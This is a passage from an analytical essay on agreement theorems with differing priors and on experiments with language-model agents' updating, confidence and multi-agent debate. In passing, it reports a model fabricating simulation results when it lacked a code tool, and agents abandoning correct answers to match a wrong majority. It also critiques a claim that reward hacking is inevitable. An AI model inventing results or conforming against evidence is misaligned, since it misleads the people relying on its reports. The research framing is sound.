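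In the four-state example of old and young men and women, A learns the person's sex and then considers "old" and "young" equally likely. B learns the person's age. If the person is young, B considers both sexes equally likely, but if the person is old, B considers a woman twice as likely as a man. If a common prior gave "old woman" a weight of 1, A's posteriors would require a weight of 1 for "young woman", B's would then require 1 for "young man", and A's would require 1 for "old man". But B's posterior for old people would then require a weight of 2 for "old woman", not 1. No common prior exists, so there must be a bet that both would accept.

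| True state | B pays A |
|---|---|
| Old woman | −4 |
| Young woman | 5 |
| Old man | 7 |
| Young man | −6 |

A expects to gain 1/2 whether it learns "man" or "woman". B expects to gain 1/3 if it learns "old" and 1/2 if it learns "young". Both expect a gain in all four states, so it is common knowledge that both expect to gain, even though the payments sum to zero.

Samet's proof is geometric. The priors that could have produced A's posteriors form a convex set, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The priors that could have produced B's posteriors form another. Any point in both sets is a common prior. If the sets do not overlap, a flat boundary separates them, and its equation gives the payments in the bet.

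The test detects a difference in priors only if the difference remains in the posteriors. If A and B start with priors of 0.3 and 0.6 and then both learn the answer, their posteriors match and no such bet exists.

A bet between two subsystems only moves money within the system, but an outsider who bets with both could take money out. Cowen and Hanson note that a group can avoid combinations of bets that guarantee it a loss only if all its members offer the same odds. An outsider could buy the ticket from A for 0.35 and sell an identical ticket to B for 0.55. Whatever happens, the outsider gains 0.20 and A and B together lose 0.20.

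### Whether more shared data removes the difference

A difference in priors often matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose a supplier's updates cause faults either 60% or 40% of the time. Reasoner A gives the 60% rate a probability of 1%, and reasoner B gives it 99%. Each fault multiplies both reasoners' odds on the 60% rate by 1.5, and each update without a fault divides them by 1.5. After 100 updates with 60 faults, the odds have grown by a factor of about 3,300. A's probability is now 97% and B's is over 99.99%, so the gap has shrunk from 98 percentage points to about 3.

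Savage proved in the 1950s that seeing the same data can bring people with different priors to agree, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Suppose one reasoner, A, gives a probability of zero to everything to which another, B, gives zero. Then A is certain that their forecasts of all later data will become almost identical as both see more of the same data. The condition matters because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

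In the example, A and B also agreed on how likely each observation was under each hypothesis. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that even vanishingly small uncertainty about these likelihoods can leave reasoners with large disagreements after infinitely many shared observations.

Suppose that A and B are unsure whether a machine has a hidden fault. A gives the fault a prior probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1. Both believe that an alarm sounds on 70% of days if there is a fault and on 30% if there is not. The alarm sounds on 550 of 1,000 days. If both are certain of the two rates, the evidence favours a fault by a factor of about 6 × 10³⁶, and both become practically certain that there is one.

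Now suppose that both allow a 1% chance that the alarm is badly set, in which case every rate is equally likely whether or not there is a fault. A result of 550 is ten standard deviations from the expected 700 and even further from 300. Both conclude that the alarm is badly set and that its rate is not evidence about the fault. A returns to 0.9 and B to 0.1. If the alarm keeps sounding on 55% of days, further data will never bring them to agreement.

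More data can even undo an agreement. Suppose A still expects rates of 70% and 30%, but B expects 72% and 28%, and the alarm sounds on 70% of days. After 1,000 days, 700 alarms fit both expectations reasonably well, and both reasoners give the fault a probability of at least 99%. After 100,000 days, 70,000 alarms still fit A's expectation perfectly but are 14 standard deviations below B's. B concludes that the alarm is badly set, and its probability for the fault returns to 0.1. This would happen even if B had started with a one-in-a-billion chance that the alarm was badly set, instead of 1%.

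The effect of a small doubt depends on how the reasoners spread it over the possible rates. Acemoglu and colleagues find, roughly, that disagreement can persist if the probability of a rate falls slowly as it gets further from the expected one, as with a power law, but not if it falls very fast, as with a normal distribution.

The difficulty disappears if every long-run rate has only one possible explanation. If A and B were both sure that the alarm sounds on more than half of days only when there is a fault, the observed rate would settle the question. Inspecting some machines would also help, because A and B could learn how often the alarm sounds when there is a fault.

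### How far apart two priors are

The economist Ziv Hellman defined a measure of the difference between priors, called prior distance, in 2013. As Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, restates it, the prior distance ν between priors x and y is the smallest possible value of

‖x − p‖₁ + ‖y − p‖₁,

where p can be any probability distribution and ‖x − p‖₁ is the sum of the differences between x and p over all states, ignoring signs. If each reasoner has one prior, ν is simply ‖x − y‖₁. Priors of 0.3 and 0.6 for a yes-or-no question have a distance of |0.3 − 0.6| + |0.7 − 0.4| = 0.6. If several priors fit a reasoner's posteriors, ν is the distance between the closest pair, and it is 0 if a common prior exists.

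Prior distance limits disagreement and betting. Before any evidence, two reasoners' estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 can differ by at most ν/2, which is 0.3 in this example. Their expected gains from a bet can total at most ν times the largest payment. Hellman also proved that when reasoners learn more and their partitions become finer, the distance between the priors that fit their posteriors cannot increase. In the four-state example, if B announces "old", A learns the exact state. This removes the conflict between the four posteriors, so a common prior fits the remaining beliefs.

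### Nayebi's upper bound

Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, used this idea to extend Aaronson's bound for reasoners with a common prior to agents with different ones. The agents can be people or AI systems, and Nayebi treats the alignment of AI with human preferences as a problem of reaching agreement. The model has these quantities:

- M is the number of tasks. Each has a quantity between 0 and 1 to estimate, such as how harmful an answer is.
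- N is the number of agents.
- D is the number of possible states in the largest task.
- ν is the prior distance.
- ε is the largest difference allowed between two agents' estimates.
- δ is the allowed probability of failure.

Nayebi's algorithm has two stages for each task. The agents announce their estimates until their posteriors fit some common prior. They then adopt this prior and continue with Aaronson's protocol. Nayebi's theorem is that the agents agree after a number of messages of order

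MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The term with D comes from the search for a common prior. Each of the N agents' partitions can split fewer than D times, and Nayebi argues that as long as the agents disagree, at least one partition splits in every N messages or so. The search therefore takes about N²D messages per task. The other term is the number of messages Aaronson's protocol needs when the agents form a ring and all pairs must agree at once, so it doesn't depend on D.

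Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in 2³⁰ ways, so D is about 1.07 billion. For two agents, one task and ε = δ = 0.1, the term with D is about 4.3 billion messages and doubles with each additional fact, while the other term is about 1.3 million.

The argument for the search stage appears to have a gap. Suppose two agents have no private evidence and assign an event prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. When they announce these numbers, neither learns anything, so no partition splits. No common prior fits their posteriors, so the search never ends. An extra assumption would repair the theorem, for example that the agents have enough private evidence between them for their announcements to remove the conflict. The agents could also adopt a compromise prior, but then their agreement would come from changing their priors rather than from updating on evidence.

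### Nayebi's lower bounds

Nayebi also proves three lower bounds on the number of bits agents must exchange in the worst case. The last column gives each formula's value for one task, two agents, ε = 0.1, ν = 0.6 and D = 2³⁰, ignoring constant factors.

| Which protocols the bound covers | Minimum number of bits, in order of size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All protocols | MN² log(1/ε) | 13 |
| "Smooth" protocols, which end with the agents' posteriors closer together than their priors were | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) | 16 |
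| Protocols that first build a common prior, using messages that each shift the odds only a little | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) | 2.6 billion |

The general bound doesn't measure how much more agents must communicate when their priors differ, because the proof in Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, gives all agents the same uniform prior. The bound grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and Nayebi concludes from this that nobody can efficiently align AI with "all human values". But proportional growth is mild unless the number of values is astronomical. For a million tasks, two agents would need to exchange about 13 million bits, which is less than two megabytes.

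The N² growth is also doubtful for agents with a common prior. Suppose all the agents communicate through a hub, and each agent and the hub exchange Aaronson's two-bit messages. They schedule a message only when the prior implies that the two are still too likely to disagree. By the mean-square argument, each agent-hub pair needs on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, so N agents need on the order of N/(δε²) bits. For fixed ε and δ, this is less than N² log(1/ε) when N is large enough.

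The bound for smooth protocols adds little, because in Nayebi's theorem ν is at most 1 and ε is below 1/2, so adding ν to log₂(1/ε) less than doubles it.

Only the third bound grows with D, and it applies to a narrow class of protocols. In these protocols, a message of b bits can be at most βᵇ times as likely in one state as in another, where β is a constant such as 3. The agents must also reach agreement by satisfying what Hellman and Samet call canonical equalities. These conditions on the ratios between posteriors, like the check around the four states, hold when the posteriors fit a common prior.

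An ordinary report of a fact breaks the rule about messages. If A sends "disk 7 has failed" only when it is true, the message is impossible in every state where disk 7 works, so no finite β is large enough. But such reports can be far more efficient. Suppose A has observed fifteen of the thirty facts and B the other fifteen. If they send each other their observations, 30 bits in all, both then know the state and agree exactly, whatever their priors were. Collina and colleagues' calibrated parties also agree without a common prior, and their limit on the number of rounds doesn't depend on D, although they need a record of past outcomes. So Nayebi has not shown that growth with D is unavoidable for every protocol.

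The theorem also assumes that exactly one chain of overlapping cells links any two states. The posteriors then can't conflict as they do in the four-state example, because there is no closed loop. If the posteriors give every possible state a positive probability, some common prior already fits them. The agents could then start the standard protocol without a search, though δ would be a probability under that prior.

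In slides for a June 2026 talk, Nayebi states this bound informally for "well-behaved finite-bit Bayesian communication". That description is too broad, since it also covers two Bayesians who send each other fifteen bits.

Different priors still cause problems when nobody has observed the facts that matter. If neither A nor B knows whether disk 7 has failed, they can share everything they know and still disagree about it. They then have to settle on a common prior. Specifying a probability for each of the 2³⁰ states would take over a billion numbers, but if the thirty facts are independent, thirty numbers are enough.

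### Agents with limited computation

Nayebi also extends Aaronson's sampling method for bounded reasoners to agents with different priors, who can draw samples from one another's priors. Nayebi proves that these agents can still agree, but the bound on the time they need is exponential in D. One term raises B, the number of branches at each level of the sampling tree, to a power that grows slightly faster than N²D. For ε = 0.1, B is at least 400, so with two agents and thirty yes-or-no facts, this term has more than 11 billion digits.

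Much of this computation may come from the method of proof. For two agents who already share a prior, with ε = δ = 1/2, Nayebi estimates 10^(10^13.28) subroutine calls, which has about 19 trillion digits. Aaronson's estimate for the same tolerances has about 11,000 digits. Both are upper limits for particular algorithms, so agreement may need less computation.

Nayebi's lower bound for bounded agents covers only protocols that use sampling trees. If two priors differ only in a very unlikely state, an agent that learns about the priors by sampling needs on the order of 1/ν samples to find the difference, where ν is the distance between the priors. Nayebi sets ν to about e^(−D), so the agent needs about e^D samples. But when the priors are this close, the agents' initial estimates differ by at most e^(−D)/2, so they already agree to within any practical ε, and evidence that could separate them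 would almost never appear. The protocol needs the samples only because it must find a common prior before it does anything else.

Nayebi concludes from these results that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" when the state space is large and computation is limited. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The results support a weaker claim, that a limited number of samples will miss some rare states. For example, a test of a million cases will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a billion. Whether an AI system exploits the missed states depends on what it is trying to achieve, and Nayebi's agents only try to estimate the same quantities.

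Nayebi defends the use of ideal Bayesians as a best case. If perfect reasoners with perfect communication need too many messages, people and real AI systems should need at least as many. This is a good argument when a bound covers all protocols, but the bounds that grow with D cover only restricted classes, and real agents can choose a protocol outside them. Nayebi's own advice also depends on exploiting the structure of a task, by agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating testing on the states where a mistake would do the most harm.

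## Whether language-model agents meet the theorem's conditions

Aumann's theorem applies to reasoners that share a prior, condition on their evidence and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors. A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on its context, the text it is processing. An agent built on a language model uses it repeatedly to write messages, run tools and reply to other agents.

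### Weights as a prior

Many AI systems consist of several copies of one model or of several models trained on similar data. Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that a model's weights, not its training data, are the closest thing it has to a prior. Two models trained on the same text from different random starting points end up with different weights, and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) changes them again. So, strictly speaking, two distinct models never share a prior.

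Copies of one model have identical weights, so in the same context they assign the same probabilities to every possible output. The theorem, however, needs one consistent set of probabilities for events in the world. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested for this consistency by asking three models about related future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. A consistent reasoner gives the same probability to two descriptions of one event, gives probabilities that add up to 1 for a complete set of exclusive outcomes, and never considers a score of at least 95% more likely than a score of at least 90%.

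When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the answers broke these rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the related questions were asked in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of 30 cases and Gemma 4 31B in one. Random variation between outputs may explain some of the difference. Still, two copies in separate conversations can't rely on their shared weights to give them the same prior. A developer can reduce the problem by writing the prior into each copy's context, and Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents keep an explicit record of their probabilities for this reason.

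Copies that continue to train separately drift further apart. Suppose subsystem A trains on server logs and subsystem B on customer complaints. If training worked exactly like Bayesian conditioning, their weights at the time of separation would still encode a common prior, and whatever each learned later would be private evidence. But training changes weights in small steps that reduce error or increase reward. The result also depends on the order of the examples, the training settings and the behaviour developers rewarded, and new training can erase old knowledge. The difference between A and B therefore comes from both evidence and side effects of training, and neither subsystem can tell how much comes from each.

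### How models update

Filbry and colleagues also compared models' updates with exact Bayesian ones. In one test, a model had to identify which of eight fictional protein classes a sample belonged to. The prompt contained the prior, the probabilities of every experimental result and the results so far, and the model replied with a posterior. In another, the model played Twenty Questions about animals, and they calculated the correct posterior from the model's own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal.

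Five openly available models all departed far from Bayes' rule when they answered without first writing out any reasoning. After several experiments, the probability they gave to the true answer was at least 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, three models came close to the exact posteriors in the protein test, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian's performance. In Twenty Questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

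In a harder version of the protein test, the posterior had no exact formula and had to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but made up simulation results when it couldn't run code. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior. Two copies with the same weights and evidence can therefore reach very different estimates if one has more time to reason or better tools, as with the bounded reasoners who tested a number for primality.

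The protein test is easier than most real problems because the prompt supplies every probability that Bayes' rule needs. In simulated trials, where models had to judge the strength of evidence themselves, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found only a moderate correlation between large models' stated posteriors and Bayesian ones. The models deviated even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five families of models without fine-tuning and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

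Models also change their answers without new evidence. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked GPT-4o the same difficult science questions three times with identical prompts, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when a prompt showed its earlier answer and asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when the prompt asked it to reconsider, although a Bayesian would treat both requests as irrelevant to the question.

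### What the messages report

When all the agents read the same transcript, and each agent's instructions state that they all do, the messages in it can come close to being common knowledge. The agents' posteriors become common knowledge this way only if each message states the estimate its sender would act on.

Stated confidence is often a poor guide to that estimate. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities these models assign to possible outputs distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the overconfidence to a small group of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them made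 the models' stated confidence considerably better calibrated.

Researchers disagree about where stated confidence comes from. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes it as a separate assessment that the model computes after answering. The model's internal state just before the answer only weakly predicted stated confidence, and changing that state had no effect on the confidence stated. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 27B this state helped to predict both stated confidence and a partly independent measure based on the model's output probabilities. On both accounts, a stated "80%" is not a direct reading of the probability that produced the answer. Examining the internal state would not solve the problem either, because in Gemma it distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than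 chance.

Another way to get a probability estimate from a model is to ask it the same question many times and count its answers. Shi and colleagues did this in their maze experiment, sampling ten responses per message. GPT-4.1-mini solved more mazes with this method than with stated probabilities, but the method made no difference for GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers usually agreed with each other more than their accuracy justified.

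Agents in most debates exchange answers and arguments without any probabilities, and this can hide what they know. An example from Shi and colleagues, retold here for two subsystems, shows how. A knows x and z, B knows y, and each value is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The probability that removing an update is the right choice is

0.5 + 0.20x + 0.15xy + 0.10xyz.

Suppose x is +1. A's estimate is 0.70, so it recommends removal. B infers x from this recommendation, and its estimate becomes 0.85 if y is +1 or 0.55 if y is −1. B recommends removal either way, so A learns nothing about y. If y is −1 and z is +1, the true probability is 0.45 and they should keep the update. If B had sent its estimate of 0.55 instead of a recommendation, A could have worked out y and reached 0.45. Exchanging only recommendations leads to the wrong choice in a quarter of all cases.

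### Konigsberg's "pseudo-disagreement"

Konigsberg thinks that language models fail Aumann's conditions because they have no beliefs, which is a more basic reason than different weights or poor updating. The manuscript is a draft, and according to a note in it, all its citations still need independent checking, but its argument is clear enough to test.

According to Konigsberg, a belief is about the world, whereas a language model's probabilities are about sequences of tokens. A model may write "the probability of rain is 70%" because this is a likely continuation of the text, without having assigned 0.7 to rain. A model also computes a new output from a longer context instead of revising a lasting belief, as a believer does. Finally, a belief belongs to someone for whom the question means something. Two copies of a model with the same prompt have no private information, so any difference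 between their answers comes from random sampling.

Konigsberg calls a difference between outputs "pseudo-disagreement" when it comes from sampling or from using different models. Genuine disagreement requires a common prior and different evidence. We can rule out some states of the world by learning that a Bayesian disagrees, but when a model gives a different answer, we supposedly learn only about the model. On this view, debates and votes among models lack the authority of expert disagreement.

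Part of this argument adds conditions that aren't in Aumann's theorem. The proof only adds up probabilities, so it would work equally well for a program with no stake in the answer. The theorem doesn't require a lasting mental state either. A model that computes a fresh estimate from a longer transcript does what conditioning on a smaller cell requires, provided the estimate is correct. The tests of consistency and updating directly measure whether it is correct.

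Konigsberg's point about private information holds for copies with identical contexts, but agents in a working system often have different contexts. Copies that have read different documents or run different tests have private information and can disagree because of it.

Differences between models can also carry information about the world. If one model's training data ended a year later than another's, it may be able to report who won an election that the other can only forecast. Its answer differs because its training data included the result, although Konigsberg classes this as a difference in how the models turn inputs into outputs, not as evidence.

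Even when two models have the same evidence, one model's answer is informative if it correlates with the truth. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If the first answers "yes", the probability of "yes" is 80%. It rises to about 94% if the second also answers "yes" and falls to 50% if the second answers "no". Konigsberg remarks that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing anything. A doctor still has good reason to be less sure of a patient's temperature if two thermometers give different readings.

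Hao and colleagues' data show the same effect in copies of one model. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. A single copy was right 75% of the time overall, but the copies' answers were right only 37% of the time on questions where they disagreed. Konigsberg accepts that disagreement can reveal a difficult or ambiguous question, but calls this information about the models and the prompt. For someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer, disagreement is also evidence that the answer may be wrong.

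Konigsberg is right, though, that disagreement between two copies with the same context doesn't mean that either has seen something the other missed, so a debate in which each looks for the other's hidden evidence would be pointless. They can instead average their estimates, as with any other sampling noise, or spend more computation on the question.

### Errors that models share

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while for human forecasters it is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

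*TRACE* (2026) gives a standard formula for the effect of such correlations. If n agents have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2, and a thousand would be worth only 1.3. *TRACE* accordingly describes the application of Aumann's theorem to debates between language models as "a modeling assumption, not a theorem".

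Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models don't share a bias. If an unlikely event happens, all well-informed forecasters will be wrong in the same direction, and two perfect Bayesians who had reached agreement would have identical errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions, where two models that are both wrong can still choose different answers. Two models chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were both accurate. Replacing weaker models with stronger ones may therefore make a group's remaining errors harder to detect.

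### Discussions in which everyone has the same evidence

Most experiments on groups of models give every agent the same question and no private information. In that setting, perfect Bayesians with a common prior would agree before exchanging any messages, so any initial disagreement comes from different weights, limited computation or random sampling. The preprint *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) examined how discussion affects this disagreement.

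Seven models from seven companies judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct, and Shu checked their verdicts by running the code. The models first judged alone. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six models' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning, then judged again. Among the 291 pieces for which all seven gave a readable verdict in every round, the models were unanimous on 39.5% at first, 95.2% after one round of discussion and 99.3% after three. The accuracy of the majority verdict rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

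Before discussion, the majority verdict was wrong on 24 pieces. At least one model dissented on 16 of them, a sign that the verdict might be wrong. After three rounds of discussion, 22 verdicts were wrong, all of them unanimous. When a model changed its verdict in the first round, it moved towards the majority of its peers 96% of the time.

Shu repeated the first round of discussion with less information and compared the results on the 280 pieces that had readable verdicts in every condition.

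| What each model saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first judgement) | 43% |
| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78% |
| Only a request to take a second look | 84% |
| The other models' real verdicts | 90% |
| The real verdicts and extracts of the reasoning | 94% |

Most of the convergence therefore happened without communication, and the reasoning added only about four percentage points to the effect of the verdicts. Shu showed at most 400 characters of each argument, so longer excerpts might have had more influence. The 291 pieces of code were also easier than average, because the models, one in particular, often gave unreadable replies on disputed pieces. The pattern was the same when Shu left that model out.

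Hao and colleagues tested five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 questions. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three conditions: after a request to reconsider, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. When only asked to reconsider, the copies changed 37% of their answers. Majority votes over all 4,900 questions were right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.4% after reconsideration. A full discussion also gave 77.4%, but used 57% more tokens. The share of answers that models change when only asked to reconsider ranges from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same test, so an experiment without a reconsideration-only control could easily mistake instability for persuasion.

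Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found in *Can AI Agents Agree?* that groups of language-model agents did not reliably settle on a common number, even when no agent was trying to disrupt the group, and that larger groups did worse.

### When a minority is right

A group benefits from discussion only if correct agents sometimes persuade a wrong majority. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured how often agents switch to the majority's answer in ordinary debates between copies of Qwen3-8B. Depending on the test, agents with the right answer joined a wrong majority in 23% to 51% of cases, while agents with the wrong answer joined a right majority in 65% to 79%. A method that adjusts how much each agent takes from the others reduced the rate of joining a wrong majority to between 13% and 18%.

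Hao and colleagues controlled the number of correct peers by choosing which answers a copy of the model saw from four others. The copy's accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four answers was correct, 14.0% with one correct, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer helped a little against three wrong ones, but the number of peers on each side mattered far more.

The effect of discussion depends heavily on the agents' initial answers. On the logic puzzles in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority gave the right final answer more than 97% of the time. Weaker models struggled to judge the quality of other agents' arguments.

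### Discussions in which agents have different evidence

The agreement theorems should be most useful when agents have private information, which gives them a reason to talk. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the hidden profile, a design from social psychology. Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers. All of them know two advantages of the first supplier, and each also knows a different advantage of the second. Each agent alone prefers the first supplier, although the second has four advantages and the first has only two. The group will agree on the wrong supplier unless the agents share the facts that only they know.

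These tasks form a test called HiddenBench. A single model can solve each task when it has all the facts, so a group that fails has failed to combine its information. *Consilience* (2026) describes the test's 65 tasks and reports that groups of language models repeat many of the failures of human groups, which spend too much time on facts everyone already knows.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) offers a model of when discussion can correct a wrong majority. It depends on three rates:

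- c is the rate at which agents withhold dissent.
- a is the rate at which they adopt an answer as their own after stating it.
- γ is the rate at which they correct wrong answers after seeing dissent, minus the rate at which they abandon right ones.

Discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if c is below

γ / (γ + a).

If γ were 0.1 and a were 0.3, for example, agents would have to withhold dissent less than a quarter of the time. The model's predictions matched results on HiddenBench and a medical test, where discussion helped less the more often agents withheld dissent. Telling agents not to withhold dissent made discussion more helpful.

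Switching off the models' reasoning also increased the benefit of discussion, because agents that reasoned were more likely to stick to the answers they had stated and less likely to reconsider a minority's answer. This is compatible with Filbry and colleagues' finding that reasoning brings updates closer to Bayes' rule, because calculating a posterior from given probabilities is a different task from changing an answer when another agent objects. Agents without reasoning don't necessarily do better overall, since they may start from worse answers.

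Sending more information does not guarantee that agents will combine it. In Shi and colleagues' maze experiment, GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole maze. When two copies each saw half and sent each other their full responses, they solved almost none. Sending only corrected probabilities worked better, but the copies still did far worse than one copy that saw the whole maze.

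### Conformity and evidence

Other agents' answers are evidence, so an agent can move towards the majority without conforming. A Bayesian who trusted six independent judges would often adopt their verdict without hearing their reasons. When Shu used random verdicts, 90% of the models' changes followed the majority, but even this doesn't show that the models were conforming. They couldn't tell that the verdicts were random, so a reasoner that trusted its peers would have moved in the same direction.

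The more useful test is whether agents give other answers the weight they deserve. If the errors of Shu's six peers were as strongly correlated as those of the forecasting models, the peers would provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent judges. A dissenting model that was equally reliable and had checked the code separately would then have little reason to change its answer, yet dissent almost disappeared after one round.

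Hao and colleagues' data suggest that agents respond to evidence, but weakly. When copies saw only the other answers, they changed 29% of the answers they had kept on reconsideration to a peer's answer. These changes corrected 349 answers, made 295 right answers wrong and replaced 316 wrong answers with other wrong ones. After adjusting for how many peers supported each answer, copies were about nine percentage points more likely to adopt a right answer when one was available than to abandon their own right answer. But about half of the copies that kept a wrong answer on reconsideration had no correct peer to learn from.

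Arguments should matter most in the 487 cases where a copy kept its answer after reconsidering and after seeing the other answers, and changed it only after reading the reasoning. In these cases, 146 changes corrected a wrong answer and 166 replaced a correct one, so reading the arguments was no better than chance at moving the copies towards the truth.

Agents may also change their statements more than their internal state. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four models questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as Spain when asking for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After each model had answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B then switched to the wrong answer in 8% of cases, Gemma-4-E4B in 25%, Qwen3.6-27B in 39% and Llama-3.1-8B in 90%.

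Ni and Zou used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words to look for the original step in the models that had switched. In three of the four models, the step appeared among the 100 most prominent words much more often than an unrelated country or city did. In Llama, the difference was negligible until Ni and Zou hid the model's earlier answer from it, and then the step appeared there too.

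This doesn't prove that the models still "believed" the original answer. The question itself implies Spain, so a model could represent that step while accepting the wrong answer. The models that switched also represented the step behind the wrong answer, such as Italy. When Ni and Zou strengthened the internal signal for the original step, both Qwen models returned to the original answer, but Gemma did not. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) reports a similar gap in conversations between models, where internal signs of agreement lagged behind expressed agreement.

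In these experiments on shared evidence, agents converged mainly by reconsidering and by following other agents' answers, and their arguments added little. A developer who wants to use the initial disagreement has to do so before discussion removes it. Shu tested this by running the code on a fifth of the test cases and replacing one model's vote with the result, for each of the seven models in turn. Before discussion, this changed the majority verdict in 8 of 2,037 attempts, correcting it each time. After one round of discussion, it never changed the verdict.

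## Whether AI subsystems with the same goal would keep disagreeing about means

Two subsystems with the same goal can still disagree about how to achieve it. If they also share a prior, the disagreement comes from different data or different amounts of computation. Exchanging the data usually ends it, so how long it lasts depends on what slows or prevents the exchange.

### Two plans and 70 trials

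Suppose subsystems A and B must choose between plan X and plan Y, and both want only that the plan succeeds. They know that Y succeeds 60% of the time. They don't know X's success rate, and their shared prior is uniform, meaning that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A reasoner with this prior who has seen s successes in n trials of X gives the next trial a probability of success of

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

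| Evidence about plan X | Successes | Trials | Estimate for X | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 8 | 10 | 0.75 | X |
| B's | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | Y |
| A's and B's together | 38 | 70 | 0.54 | Y |

A and B prefer different plans although neither has made a mistake. Once they exchange their counts, both estimate 0.54 and choose Y. If they had averaged their first estimates instead, they would have reached 0.625 and chosen X, because a simple average gives A's 10 trials as much weight as B's 60.

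A's estimate is enough for B only if B knows how many trials A ran. Two successes in two trials give 0.75, and so do 74 in 98 trials, but B should move to 0.52 after the first result and to 0.66 after the second. X becomes the better choice if A's 0.75 comes from more than 38 trials.

A and B also need to know whether their evidence overlaps. If A's ten trials were already among B's 60, the correct estimate is 0.50, but adding the counts includes those ten trials twice and gives 0.54. The error doesn't change their choice here, but it would lead both subsystems to choose X if Y succeeded 52% of the time. They can avoid it by labeling every trial and sending the labels with the counts.

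### How close the estimates need to be

Subsystems don't need identical estimates to work together. Let a(X) be A's estimate of plan X's value and b(X) be B's, and suppose that for every plan the two estimates differ by at most ε. If A's favourite is X and B's favourite is Y, then

b(X) ≥ a(X) − ε ≥ a(Y) − ε ≥ b(Y) − 2ε.

B's estimate for X is at most ε below A's, A rates X at least as high as Y, and A's estimate for Y is at most ε below B's. B therefore rates A's favourite, X, at most 2ε below its own favourite, Y, and the same reasoning applies to A. The gap can reach this limit. If A rates both plans at 0.60, with X very slightly ahead, and B rates X at 0.55 and Y at 0.65, then ε is 0.05 and B rates X 0.10 below Y.

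The two losses also share this limit. Add what A thinks it would lose by accepting Y to what B thinks it would lose by accepting X:

[a(X) − a(Y)] + [b(Y) − b(X)] = [a(X) − b(X)] + [b(Y) − a(Y)] ≤ 2ε.

At least one of them can therefore accept the other's plan and expect to lose no more than ε. Before they pool their trials, A expects to lose 0.15 by accepting Y, and B expects to lose 0.10 by accepting X. If B gave way because it expects to lose less, they would both choose X, which is the worse plan on all the evidence. Giving way is therefore a good rule when their estimates are already close, but otherwise exchanging evidence is much better.

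The argument covers only the loss each subsystem expects. Two subsystems' estimates can be close to each other but far from the estimate they would reach by pooling their information, as in the example of the two random bits.

### Agreeing about many plans

Aaronson proves a bound on the length of a conversation about one quantity. The following bound for M plans extends his proof and does not appear in his paper. Each message contains the speaker's estimate for each of the M plans, a number between 0 and 1.

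Let aᵢ be the estimate A has just announced for plan i, and bᵢ the estimate B holds after hearing the message. Aaronson's identity holds for each plan separately:

mean of (bᵢ − aᵢ)² = mean of bᵢ² − mean of aᵢ².

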